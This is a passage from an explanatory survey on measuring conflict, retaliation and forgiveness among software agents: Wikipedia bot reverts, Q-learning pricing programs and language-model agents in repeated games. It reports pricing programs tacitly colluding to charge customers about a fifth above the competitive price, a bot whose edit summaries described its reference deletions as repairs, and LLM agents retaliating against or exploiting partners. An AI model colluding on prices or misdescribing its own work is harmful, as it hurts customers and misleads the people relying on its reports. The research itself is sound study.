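- **Latency** is the average of the base-ten logarithm of the seconds between successive reverts. The logarithm stops one long gap from swamping the rest. Gaps of 100 seconds and 1,000,000 seconds give a latency of 4, or 10,000 seconds, which is just under three hours. Their ordinary average is almost six days.
- **Imbalance** is the difference between the two editors' numbers of reverts, divided by the total.
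- **Reciprocity** is the number of times the reverting side changes, divided by the number of times it could have changed.

Imbalance and reciprocity can differ, as these sequences of five reverts between editors X and Y show:

| Who reverts, in order | Imbalance | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, X, Y, X | 1/5 | 4/4 |
| X, X, X, Y, Y | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| X, X, X, X, X | 5/5 | 0/4 |

In most human pairs, as in the last row, one editor reverted another who never reverted back. Bot pairs were more balanced and much slower. Their typical response time was about a month, whereas human response times clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues attribute the bots' slowness to the fact that bots go through articles systematically and Wikipedia limits how fast they may edit, while people can get live alerts about the pages they follow. The one-month response time therefore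 probably reflects how often a bot returns to the same page.

### Reading the reverts in context

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) repeated the study with 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another, from seven language editions up to the end of 2016. Of the 561,936 reverts in articles, 93.9% drew no revert in return on the same article, and the median revert undid an edit that was 62 days old.

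They then traced individual cases through page histories, talk pages and the applications that bot owners must file before a bot may run. In one case, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. This left an older title redirecting to a page that was itself a redirect, and a bot called Xqbot corrected the link within five hours. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot corrected the link again. Its edit restored the exact text from before Xqbot's edit, so the fingerprint method counts it as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot. But the disagreement was between the two editors, and both bots were running the same code to repair the links.

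Geiger and Halfaker classified the rest using the short summaries that bots attach to their edits. They wrote more than 60 search patterns for these summaries and checked random samples of the matches by hand. Repairing links of this kind and updating links between language editions accounted for 95.8% of the bot-bot reverts in articles. Much of the remainder was also routine. For example, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes it when the lock expires.

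They estimate that at most 4% of the reverts were real conflict. That figure includes all the reverts they could not classify, since any of these might have been conflict. For a stricter estimate, they kept only cases where the same two bots reverted each other more than once on a page and less than 180 days passed before each revert. About 30,600 reverts met both conditions, but nine in ten were routine work. The remaining 3,007 make up about 0.5% of all bot-bot reverts in articles. A rule based only on speed and repetition would therefore have flagged mostly routine work as conflict.

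Some bots did repeatedly undo each other's edits. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematical topics, wrote its links in a longer form than necessary. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. They exchanged 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT kept restoring them. Those two bots exchanged 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 in four days on a single page.

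### What the two studies support

The two studies' findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed pairs of bots over time, while Geiger and Halfaker counted the reverts between a pair on each page. When two bots repair the same kind of link, the first will sometimes overwrite the second's work on some pages, and the second will overwrite the first's on others. Added together across pages, these reverts look like a balanced conflict, even if neither bot ever reverted the other back on the same page.

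The 2017 bot study therefore supports the claim that bots often undid one another's work, in both directions and over long periods, but not the claim that most of this was conflict. The study itself noted that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between languages. It suggested that these disputes had ended by 2013, when a central database took over the links.

Geiger and Halfaker make a strong case that most of the reverts were maintenance, but their count of real fights is less certain. They worked mainly in English, and 1,722 of the 1,732 rapid, repeated reverts that they positively identified as fights came from English Wikipedia, so they may have missed fights in other language editions. A fight can also last a long time while producing few reverts. The one between Mathbot and FrescoBot lasted two and a half years but accounted for only 41 of more than half a million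 reverts.

Even the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot was not tit-for-tat retaliation. Mathbot would have restored its links no matter who had changed them, and FrescoBot would have shortened anyone's links. The two programs had incompatible instructions, and the conflict stopped when a developer changed one of them. An analyst who mistook it for a cycle of retaliation would have recommended forgiveness, but that could not have ended it, because if Mathbot had left a shortened link alone one day, it would have restored the long form the next.

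### War and peace among human editors

A log can also contain long hostile periods that are not single quarrels. DeDeo (2016), in *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia*, studied editors on 62 of the encyclopedia's most-edited pages. He represented each page's history as a string of letters, with R for a revert and C for any other edit.

DeDeo fitted a hidden Markov model to each string. The model assumes that the page is always in one of several unobserved states. Each state has its own probabilities of producing an R and of switching to each other state after an edit. The fitting procedure searches for the probabilities that make the observed string most likely, with a penalty for extra states so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns. DeDeo then divided each page's states into two groups that the model rarely moves between, and reconstructed the page's most likely path through the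 states. This path shows when the page switched groups. To exclude brief switches, DeDeo counted only those after which the page stayed in the new group for more than ten edits.

A simplified two-state example shows why the method needs long records. Suppose reverts make up 10% of edits in peace and 25% in war, and the two states start out equally likely. Each revert multiplies the odds of war by 2.5, and each other edit multiplies them by about 0.83. Twenty edits that include five reverts make the odds of war only about 6 to 1. A hundred edits that include 25 reverts make them about 10,000 to 1.

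The real pages stayed in one phase for an average of 190 days. High-conflict phases averaged 207 days and low-conflict phases 149. Reverts were about 2.5 times as common in the high-conflict phases. The page on George W. Bush changed phase only sixteen times in 45,448 edits.

But the typical pattern in the high-conflict phases was an ordinary edit followed by a revert, often because one user was repairing another's vandalism, rather than a long retaliation spiral. Runs of consecutive reverts, which DeDeo interprets as tit for tat between a few users, were more typical of the low-conflict phases. The strings also leave out who made each edit, so the model cannot show who was responding to whom.

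DeDeo looked for events that might have started the high-conflict phases and found little. Frequently blocked editors were the most active users around 212 of the 710 changes to high conflict, compared with 208 expected by chance. About 10% of all phase changes occurred within ten edits of an administrator locking or unlocking the page, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Spiral length and recovery time are both measured from a provocation, which a hostile phase may not have.

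### Coding the reason for a move

One remedy is to record why each hostile move happened. The trading firms could have their agents give a reason for every late shipment, such as an empty warehouse, a closed road or a delay by the partner. An analyst would then count a late shipment as retaliation only if the reason given was the partner's delay.

But stated reasons can be wrong. While CyberBot II was deleting references, its edit summaries described the work as rescuing sources. The firms would need to compare a sample of the reasons with independent evidence, such as stock levels and the carrier's delivery scans. Geiger and Halfaker made similar checks, found that a search pattern for link repairs was also matching other work, and corrected it.

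The record should also show whom a move was aimed at. Newcomb and Mangane, in *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, examined four Wikipedia bots over three weeks in January 2019. In 93% of the cases where people undid AnomieBOT's edits to articles, they were also undoing another person's edit. The bot had usually tidied up a contribution that somebody else then rejected. Newcomb and Mangane found malfunctions but no conflict between bots, although three weeks could easily miss a dispute that recurs every month or two. *The Third Man*, a study of hierarchy among Wikipedia editors, counts deletions of other users' text as "acts of aggression". That definition would class many of the reverts of AnomieBOT's edits as aggression against the bot.

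### Modelling the timing

When nobody recorded why each side acted, an analyst can test whether one side's hostile acts make the other side's more frequent afterwards. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and Yasseri (2016) did this in *Dynamics of Disagreement* for about 4.7 million reverts among Wikipedia editors. They looked for cases where editor A reverted editor B and B reverted A within 24 hours. For comparison, they shuffled the times of each editor's reverts within 24-hour windows. The shuffling kept the same editors, pairs and busy periods but removed any systematic link between an attack and a response.

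In all but the Chinese and Japanese editions of the 13 language editions, editors reverted back more often and sooner than in the shuffled data. Up to half of these responses came on a different article from the original revert. An editor who reverts back on the same article may only want the lost text restored, so a response elsewhere is better evidence of retaliation. The researchers still caution that observational data can hardly ever establish a cause.

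A self-exciting model estimates how strong the effect is. It gives the rate of B's hostile acts at time t as

μ(t) + the sum of α × e^(−β(t − s)) over A's earlier hostile acts,

where s is the time of each of those acts. The term μ(t) is the rate at which B would commit hostile acts anyway, α is the immediate increase after an act by A, and β is how quickly that increase fades. Each act by A then causes n = α/β further acts by B on average. If A responds to B just as strongly, a single provocation leads to n + n² + n³ + …, or n/(1 − n), retaliations in total. When n reaches 1, the expected number of retaliations becomes infinite, and above 1 there is a chance that the quarrel never dies out.

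For two generous tit-for-tat agents, n is 1 − g, which gives the same mean spiral length as before, 1/g − 1.

The estimate is only as accurate as μ(t). If μ(t) omits the storm that crossed from one firm's town to the other's, the model will attribute the late valves to the late castings and overestimate n.

### Injecting a provocation at random

A researcher who controls the agents can avoid that error by creating the provocation. The researcher picks pairs at random, changes one cooperative move in each to a defection and leaves the other pairs alone. Storms and strikes affect both groups equally on average, so any systematic difference in later behavior is due to the injected move. If the injured agents defect an average of 2.4 times over the next ten rounds, and the corresponding agents in the untouched pairs defect an average of 0.4 times, the provocation caused an average of two extra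 defections per pair.

The comparison shows that the provocation caused those defections, but it cannot show that they were retaliation. If the second firm makes its valves from the castings, an injected delay in the castings will hold up the valves too. The researcher could give the second firm in half of the provoked pairs a reserve of castings. Any valve delays that continue while the reserve lasts are not due to a shortage of castings.

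*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used an injected deviation to study programs that set prices. Two sellers in a simulated market each used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error. Each program kept a table of the estimated long-term profit from every price it might charge, given the prices both had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table had 3,375 entries. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

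The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until both programs' strategies stopped changing, which typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. In their main experiment, the programs ended up earning 85% of the extra profit that two sellers could make by acting as a monopoly instead of competing.

They then forced one program to cut its price for one period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. It then returned to its learned strategy, while the other program followed its own throughout. Each session could serve as its own control, because the programs had stopped experimenting and an undisturbed pair would have gone on as before. Language-model agents can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an experiment with them needs separate, untouched pairs as controls.

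The forced cut set off a price war. Both programs charged less, then gradually raised their prices again, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and cost the program that made it 3–4% of its long-term profit on average. None of the programs had learned to punish forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that random experiments during training would have trapped any pair that did in a price war.

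After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices even further before raising them. The researchers argue that this was punishment, because a system drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to cause that further drop. When they removed the programs' memory of past prices, which made punishment impossible, the extra profits were much smaller.

In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that price rises also set off price wars, although a seller that raises its price does its competitor no harm. The pricing programs may therefore have been reacting to any unfamiliar price. Lambin goes further and argues that the apparent punishments are spurious and that high prices result from the programs learning at the same time. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also studied Q-learning sellers and reports that the most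 successful ones learned win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov), a strategy that takes no account of who was to blame.

None of this changes the finding that the forced cut brought no benefit, but it does mean that an injection study needs a third group, in which the researcher injects an unexpected favour. In the trading example, one agent would ship a day early. If its partner responded with a delay, the partner's delays after a late shipment would not be good evidence of retaliation.

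### When recovery harms other people

The pricing programs recovered quickly from a provocation, so they would do well by the measures of the last section. But when they went back to cooperating, they charged customers more. The competitive price in the simulated market was about 1.47, and nearly a fifth of the pairs that settled on a common price chose 1.78, 21% higher. Customers paid less during the price war, so they would have been better off with a pair that never resumed cooperating.

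A short recovery time between two manufacturers probably benefits their customers as well, because prompt deliveries resume sooner. Between competing sellers, it may mean only that prices went back up sooner. A study of agents that set prices should therefore record what customers paid, as well as how long the sellers took to end their conflict.

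## How do language-model agents respond to a single defection?

Researchers can force a price cut to see how a pricing program responds to one hostile move. Since 2023, researchers have run similar tests on language models by pairing a model with a scripted partner or writing a defection into its prompt.

### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) paired OpenAI's GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. They told GPT-4 that the game would last ten rounds. In each round, both players scored 8 points if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the other player scored 0.

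Against an opponent that defected once, GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected in all nine remaining rounds. It cooperated in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperated, so the single defection caused it to stop cooperating.

GPT-4 finished with 90 points and the program with 10. If GPT-4 had gone back to cooperating in round 2, it would have earned 72 and the program 82. Defecting therefore gained GPT-4 18 points but lowered the pair's combined total by 54.

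The result is hard to interpret because a player scores more by defecting against a partner that never retaliates. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the program would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round. Defection is also the equilibrium in a game of known length, but GPT-4 probably did not reason its way to it, since it played the last round like the others and ignored how likely another round was.

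In the version published in 2025, Akata and colleagues also relabelled the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, put the game inside two cover stories and ran longer games. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all of these variants. Asking it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own helped a little. In games against 195 people, this slightly increased mutual cooperation but left the players' scores about the same.

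Telling GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes had a much larger effect, and GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3. Akata and colleagues tried this because Fudenberg and colleagues had found that people forgive more when they know that moves can go wrong.

The forgiveness rate doesn't reflect this change. It was 0/1 with and without the hint, because GPT-4 faced one defection each time and defected in response. But the recovery time was two rounds with the hint, whereas cooperation never returned without it.

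A firm could easily give its purchasing agent a similar hint by telling it that deliveries are sometimes late by accident. Akata and colleagues did not test whether a partner could then exploit GPT-4 by defecting repeatedly. They also set the model to give its most likely answer every time, so each game shows one typical course of play but not how much GPT-4's behaviour varies.

Newer models may behave quite differently from GPT-4. Affonso compared 25 models and found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations of Google's Flash models. A firm that upgrades its agent to a newer model from the same company therefore can't assume the agent will treat partners as it did before.

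### Apologies and the next move

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested four recent models and let them apologise before they moved again. Between August and October 2026 they ran 8,640 short scenarios, each with two copies of the same model. A scenario had four steps:

1. The prompt told both agents how the last round had gone. The researchers chose this outcome themselves, so an agent could read that it had just defected although it had never made that choice.
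2. Each agent decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason from a list, such as remorse or repairing trust.
3. Each agent saw the other's decision, message and reason.
4. Both agents chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the scenario ended.

The researchers tested every combination of four outcomes, three sets of payoffs and four models ten times, which gives 480 scenarios. In another 7,680, the prompt also described one earlier round and who had apologised after it. In the last 480, agents could pay compensation.

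The table shows how often each agent cooperated after one of them had defected alone and apologised. It combines the scenarios with and without the earlier round, but leaves out those with compensation.

| Model | Agent that defected and apologised | Its wronged partner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

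The middle column shows repentance, in Santa-Barbara's sense of cooperating after exploiting a cooperative partner, and the last column shows forgiveness. Gemini was the most repentant of the four models, but Claude was the most forgiving.

With Gemini, both agents cooperated in at most 46% of these cases. In most of the others, the apologetic agent cooperated while its partner defected, which is also the second move of an echo. The next moves depend on whether the apologetic agent accepts this punishment, as contrite tit for tat would, or retaliates, but every scenario ended before that choice.

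The forgiveness figures are far above the 4.5% and 0.3% that Affonso reported for related Claude and Gemini models. Both the model versions and the settings differ. Affonso's agents could not apologise, and some of their partners defected in every round.

#### When an apology goes with cooperation

After defecting alone, Claude cooperated at a rate of 0.73 if it had apologised and 0.41 if it had not. Its partner cooperated at rates of 0.76 and 0.46, respectively. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they defected, so there are too few cases without an apology to compare.

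Claude's apologies were reciprocal. After defecting alone, it apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, compared with 23% if only Claude had.

Mistral apologised even when it was the victim. In all 30 scenarios where its partner had not exploited it in an earlier round, both agents apologised and then both defected. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% of the time if it had not, so an apology did not reliably predict cooperation.

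GPT-5.5 and Gemini recovered most easily from mutual defection, after which both agents cooperated in nearly every case. They recovered less easily from a lone defection, perhaps because only one side had been wronged.

Some of the defections may have been misunderstandings. The prompts called the moves Option A and Option B and stated the payoffs as penalties, so lower numbers were better. In several exchanges, Claude proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing Option A, which was the defecting move. A researcher could find such cases by asking each agent which option helps its partner.

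One set of payoffs also makes forgiveness unnecessary. In the "harsh" version, mutual cooperation gives each agent 5 penalty points, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets 10. Two agents that take turns exploiting each other also average 5, so an echo leaves them no worse off than cooperating. The formula for generous tit for tat gives a highest safe value of g of zero in this version, two thirds in the conventional version and three quarters in the mild one. The rates in the table are averages over all three versions. In the scenarios with compensation, Claude and Mistral cooperated much less after apologising under the harsh payoffs than under the other two.

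#### Compensation

In the last 480 scenarios, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. The next table covers the 30 scenarios per model in which only the apologising agent had defected. At that point it had no penalty points and its partner had 10.

| Model | Paid compensation | Average amount | Both cooperated after compensation | Both cooperated after an apology alone |
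|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | only one case |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | no cases |

For Gemini, compensation seems to have mattered a great deal. In the 22 cases where the apologising agent paid nothing, it always cooperated, but its partner defected in 18. When the agent did pay, usually enough to split the penalty evenly, its partner always cooperated.

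For Claude, the results went the other way. Mutual cooperation followed 21% of apologies with compensation and 56% of apologies without it. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that compensation makes mutual cooperation less likely.

Mistral always paid compensation, but its partner cooperated in return in only 1 of 30 cases, while the paying agent cooperated in 18. Mistral was also the only model that paid compensation after every mutual defection, and 21 of those 30 cases were immediately followed by another mutual defection.

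Ufeoshi and colleagues point out that the agents chose for themselves whether to apologise and how much to pay. An agent that is about to cooperate may be more likely to apologise, in which case the apology doesn't cause the cooperation. To test this, a researcher would have to insert apologies and payments at random.

The agents also faced only copies of themselves, whereas a supplier's agent will often run on a different model from its customer's. A wronged Mistral agent might respond better to GPT-5.5 than to another Mistral agent. Because each scenario ended after one move, the study doesn't measure how long spirals last or how long recovery takes.

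### Suspicion after a teammate's failure

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) followed agents for longer, over a series of games. Three copies of a model and one scripted teammate played together, carrying a written summary from one game to the next. In each game, every agent solved one part of a four-part password, and the team escaped if an agent submitted the whole password correctly. An agent could pay a coin to check another agent's part. The game eliminated any agent that submitted a wrong password, or a random agent if nobody submitted a password.

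Chen treats a drop in checking as trust, because an agent that skips a check is betting on its teammate. The baseline for each model is the same model with no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game:

| Model | No memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
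| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The last column averages over the ten reliable games that followed the mistake. On average over these games, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed none of the trust it would have given the teammate without the early failure, and Opus and GPT-5.1 showed only part of theirs. Sonnet checked no more than it did with a perfect teammate. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not develop trust in any teammate.

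The models also differed in whom they checked. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the culprit, up from 7%. Opus's share stayed at about a quarter, so teammates that had never made a mistake came under suspicion too. If a purchasing agent behaved like Opus, one supplier's late delivery could affect its dealings with all the others.

Failures close together had a longer effect than failures far apart. When the teammate was wrong in games 1 and 2, it drew 57% of Sonnet's checks in the games where it answered correctly. When it was wrong in games 1 and 5, it drew only 24%, about the same as after a single failure. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly changed, so the timing of the failures mainly affected which teammates the agents checked. Chen suggests that two failures in a row are easy to summarize as "unreliable", while two scattered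 ones don't form a clear pattern.

A failure after a good record could also do more lasting damage than an early one. In the last three games, GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at a teammate that had failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 82% if the failures had come in games 1 and 2. Opus showed the opposite pattern, with 39% after the later failures and 55% after the earlier ones, as if the good start still counted in the teammate's favour.

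The models checked less as the teammate kept giving correct answers, but most had not returned to their lowest level of checking by game 11, so the experiment was too short to measure their full recovery. The samples were also small, with ten runs for each pattern of failures and five with the perfect teammate.

None of this is retaliation, because a check disadvantages the agent that makes it and does not harm the teammate. The teammate was also scripted and could not respond. The study therefore shows how long a grievance can affect an agent's choices, but not how long two agents would keep hurting each other over it.

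### A forced betrayal followed by a concession

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, introduced both a provocation and its repair into a game between two agents built on Google's Gemini Pro. The agents repeatedly chose how many units to produce. For each unit it produced, an agent earned 15 points minus the two agents' total output. If both produce 5 units, each earns 25 points and neither can gain by changing only its own output. If both produce 3.75, each earns 28.1. The agents started at 5 units each and reduced their output to 3.75 by round 5.

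In round 6 the researchers overrode one agent and set its output to 5.625, the most profitable reply to the other agent's 3.75. The other agent raised its own output to 5. In round 7 the researchers cut the first agent's output to 2.5, and the other agent returned to 3.75, even though 6.25 would have been the most profitable reply.

Yao and colleagues describe this as retaliation followed by forgiveness. The agent's return to 3.75 looks cooperative, but it came after its partner had conceded more than it would have by returning to normal. The test doesn't show what the agent would have done if its partner had only gone back to 3.75, or had kept producing too much. In the trading example, the partner is like a supplier that ships late one day and sends extra castings the next.

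The agent may have chosen 5 units to retaliate, or it may just have gone back to the quantity where both agents started. The most profitable reply to 5.625 is about 4.7 units, so choosing 5 hurt its partner but also slightly reduced its own profit.

The agent's instructions may also have contributed to the retaliation. In another game, the researchers used a prompt that told agents to match a cooperative partner and punish an exploitative one. If the agents in this game had similar instructions, the retaliation came partly from following them. The researchers show only one run, with no undisturbed pair for comparison, so the result doesn't establish how often agents recover this quickly.

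### Mistaking punishment for hostility

In the tests described so far, researchers arranged the first defection. A model can also defect first itself and then misread the other player's response. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* examines this in games between a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and five fixed programs, with 50 games against each. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it chooses. The researchers cut off this reasoning after each sentence and measured how likely the model was to name each type of opponent and how likely it was to defect.

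Against tit for tat, the model's average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. The probability it assigned to the correct opponent fell from 0.56 to 0.43, as it increasingly misidentified tit for tat as a program that always defects. Tit for tat defected only in response to the model's own defections, but the model treated these responses as hostility, a mistake that contrite tit for tat is designed to prevent.

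Reasoning made the model's choices worse against tit for tat but better against the other four programs. The probability it gave to the best move against tit for tat fell from 0.71 before it began to reason to 0.35 by the end. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up wrong about tit for tat, it had the right answer earlier in its reasoning. In one such round, its reasoning confidently identified the opponent as tit for tat, then rejected that conclusion after returning to one of the model's own old defections in the record.

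The prompt showed only the last ten rounds, which made the mistake easier to make. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible history looks the same whether the partner plays tit for tat or always defects.

The mistake also lost points. The prompt gave each round a 70% chance of being followed by another. If both players are defecting, continuing to defect earns an average of 3.3 points over the rest of the game. Against tit for tat, cooperating from then on earns an average of 7, even though the first cooperation goes unrewarded.

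The researchers also used a tool that estimates which words a model's inner layers are leading toward. In one game it detected "exploit" about 600 tokens (words or parts of words) before the word appeared in the written reasoning, and some suspicions never appeared there. A log of agents' stated reasons for their moves could therefore omit the suspicion behind a defection.

This model is fairly small, and stronger ones may identify tit for tat more reliably. Some of its defections were also not retaliation. It learned to defect almost every time against a program that always cooperated, because defecting scored higher. The study reports beliefs and probabilities of defecting, but a researcher could also use its move records to calculate spiral length, recovery time and forgiveness.

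### A partner that changes its strategy

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) switched the partner's strategy partway through a game. They report that their best model took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover, while ten human players took 5.4.

These figures look unreliable. The paper doesn't name its models. According to the abstract, they adapt at least as fast as people, but according to the introduction, they adapt more slowly. The text also reports that people cooperated more than the model after the switch, while the table gives 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the model. The table lists the model's average score as 4.01 points a round. With the stated payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates 66.8% of the time can average at most 3.66, so the two figures cannot describe the same rounds.

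Recovery also means something different when a cooperative partner permanently switches to defecting, because the sensible response is to stop cooperating and a quick return to cooperation would be a mistake. The paper defines the forgiveness rate in the usual way but lists it for thirteen classical strategies and not for any language model.

### What each study measured

Only the apology study measured how models responded to defection when both agents could choose their own moves, and it stopped after one move. The other studies used scripted partners or forced moves. A scripted partner that defects once can't retaliate, so a retaliation spiral can't develop.

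| Study | Partner | Spiral length | Recovery time | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | Program that defects once | No | Two rounds with the hint about mistakes, never without it | One case per game |
| Ufeoshi and colleagues | Copy of the same model | No | No | Yes, on the next move |
| Chen | Scripted teammate | No | Partly, for checking and not for cooperation | No |
| Yao and colleagues | Agent with two forced moves | No | One run, with a forced concession | No |
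| *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* | Five fixed programs | No | No | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Strategy that changes during the game | No | Rounds needed to adapt to the change | Defined, but not given for models |

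## What happens when language-model agents deal with one another for a long time?

A retaliation spiral needs two agents that keep choosing their own moves and remember each other's defections long enough to retaliate. If a purchasing agent plays one round each working day, a late delivery stays in its prompt for two working days when the prompt lists the last two rounds, and for sixteen weeks when it lists the last 80.

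### Longer histories and cooperation

Liu and colleagues compared these situations directly by varying the visible history in their 500-round games. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the payoffs are 300, 200, 100 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- **Public goods game:** three players each keep a point or put it into a pool. Every point in the pool pays half a point to each player, so contributing helps the group but costs the contributor.
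- **Traveler's dilemma:** two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and whoever made it also takes 2 points from the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
- **Trust game:** mutual cooperation pays 10 points each and mutual defection 4. The payoff for defecting alone depends on the player's role.

They played each combination of model, game and history length three times, for a total of 756 games. The table gives cooperation rates in percent, first with two visible rounds and then with 80:

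| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
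| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Agents usually did worse with no memory than with a little. In the trust game, no model cooperated more than 15% of the time when it could see no earlier rounds.

Liu and colleagues call 18 of the 28 combinations "cursed" and the other ten "immune", but they apply both labels loosely. The cursed group includes both Mistral's 3-point drop in the trust game and GPT-OSS-120B's 85-point drop. The immune combinations are supposed to cooperate at least 95% of the time at every history length, but Llama-4-Scout almost never cooperated in the traveler's dilemma when it saw one past round, and Qwen fell to 90% in the trust game when it saw ten.

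Some of the drops in cooperation also came with much smaller drops in payoff. Qwen's cooperation in the traveler's dilemma fell from 89% to 8%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.8 to 4.0 points. The two agents had probably settled on claiming 4 each, which counts as defection but lowers each agent's payoff by just one point.

The immune combinations provide little evidence about forgiveness. Seven of the ten cooperated in at least 99.8% of moves whenever they could see any history, so the agents had almost nothing to forgive. These seven include five of the seven models in the prisoner's dilemma. Those agents can sustain cooperation for 500 rounds, but a researcher would have to introduce a defection to learn whether they can return to cooperating after one.

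### Why more memory might hurt

The models wrote out their reasoning before each move, and Liu and colleagues counted words in it. As the visible history grew, words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, while words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. The researchers conclude that the agents were thinking less about the benefits of cooperating rather than becoming more suspicious.

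They also compared words about the future with words about past patterns and risks. With 80 visible rounds, future-oriented words made up 50% of the total in the immune combinations and 34% in the cursed ones. This comparison is partly circular, because a model shown 80 rounds of defection will naturally use more words about past patterns and risks, whatever caused the defections. The list of those words includes "consistently" and "punish", while the future-oriented list includes "continue cooperat" (to catch "cooperating" and "cooperation").

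One pair of examples illustrates the change. With two visible rounds, Gemma responded to a defection in the trust game by switching to cooperation to try to disrupt the pattern. In round 256 of a run with 80 visible rounds, it noted that its partner kept defecting and continued to defect too.

To test whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, the researchers trained Mistral further on examples of such reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of this training. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Calling this forgiveness would require testing the model against a persistent defector.

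In a stronger experiment, the researchers kept the trust-game prompt at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, and it recovered less when more of the real history remained. Because the prompt length stayed the same, the old defections must have caused much of the decline in cooperation.

Reasoning before a move reduced cooperation in some cases and increased it in others. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 7% of its trust-game moves when it reasoned first and in 100% when it answered directly. In the public goods game, Gemma cooperated 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

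The researchers also mixed agents with short and long memories. In one public goods group, a GPT-OSS-20B agent that remembered two rounds cooperated 38% of the time, while its two partners, which remembered 80, cooperated 5% of the time. With Llama-4-Scout, short- and long-memory agents cooperated at nearly the same rate, and the mixed groups cooperated more than groups with only short-memory agents. A long memory on one side can therefore keep a conflict going, but doesn't always.

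All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long records better. The study reports only cooperation rates, which would be the same for an unbroken echo of alternating defections as for 250 rounds of mutual cooperation followed by 250 of mutual defection. The records of each move could show which pattern occurred.

### Deleting the record

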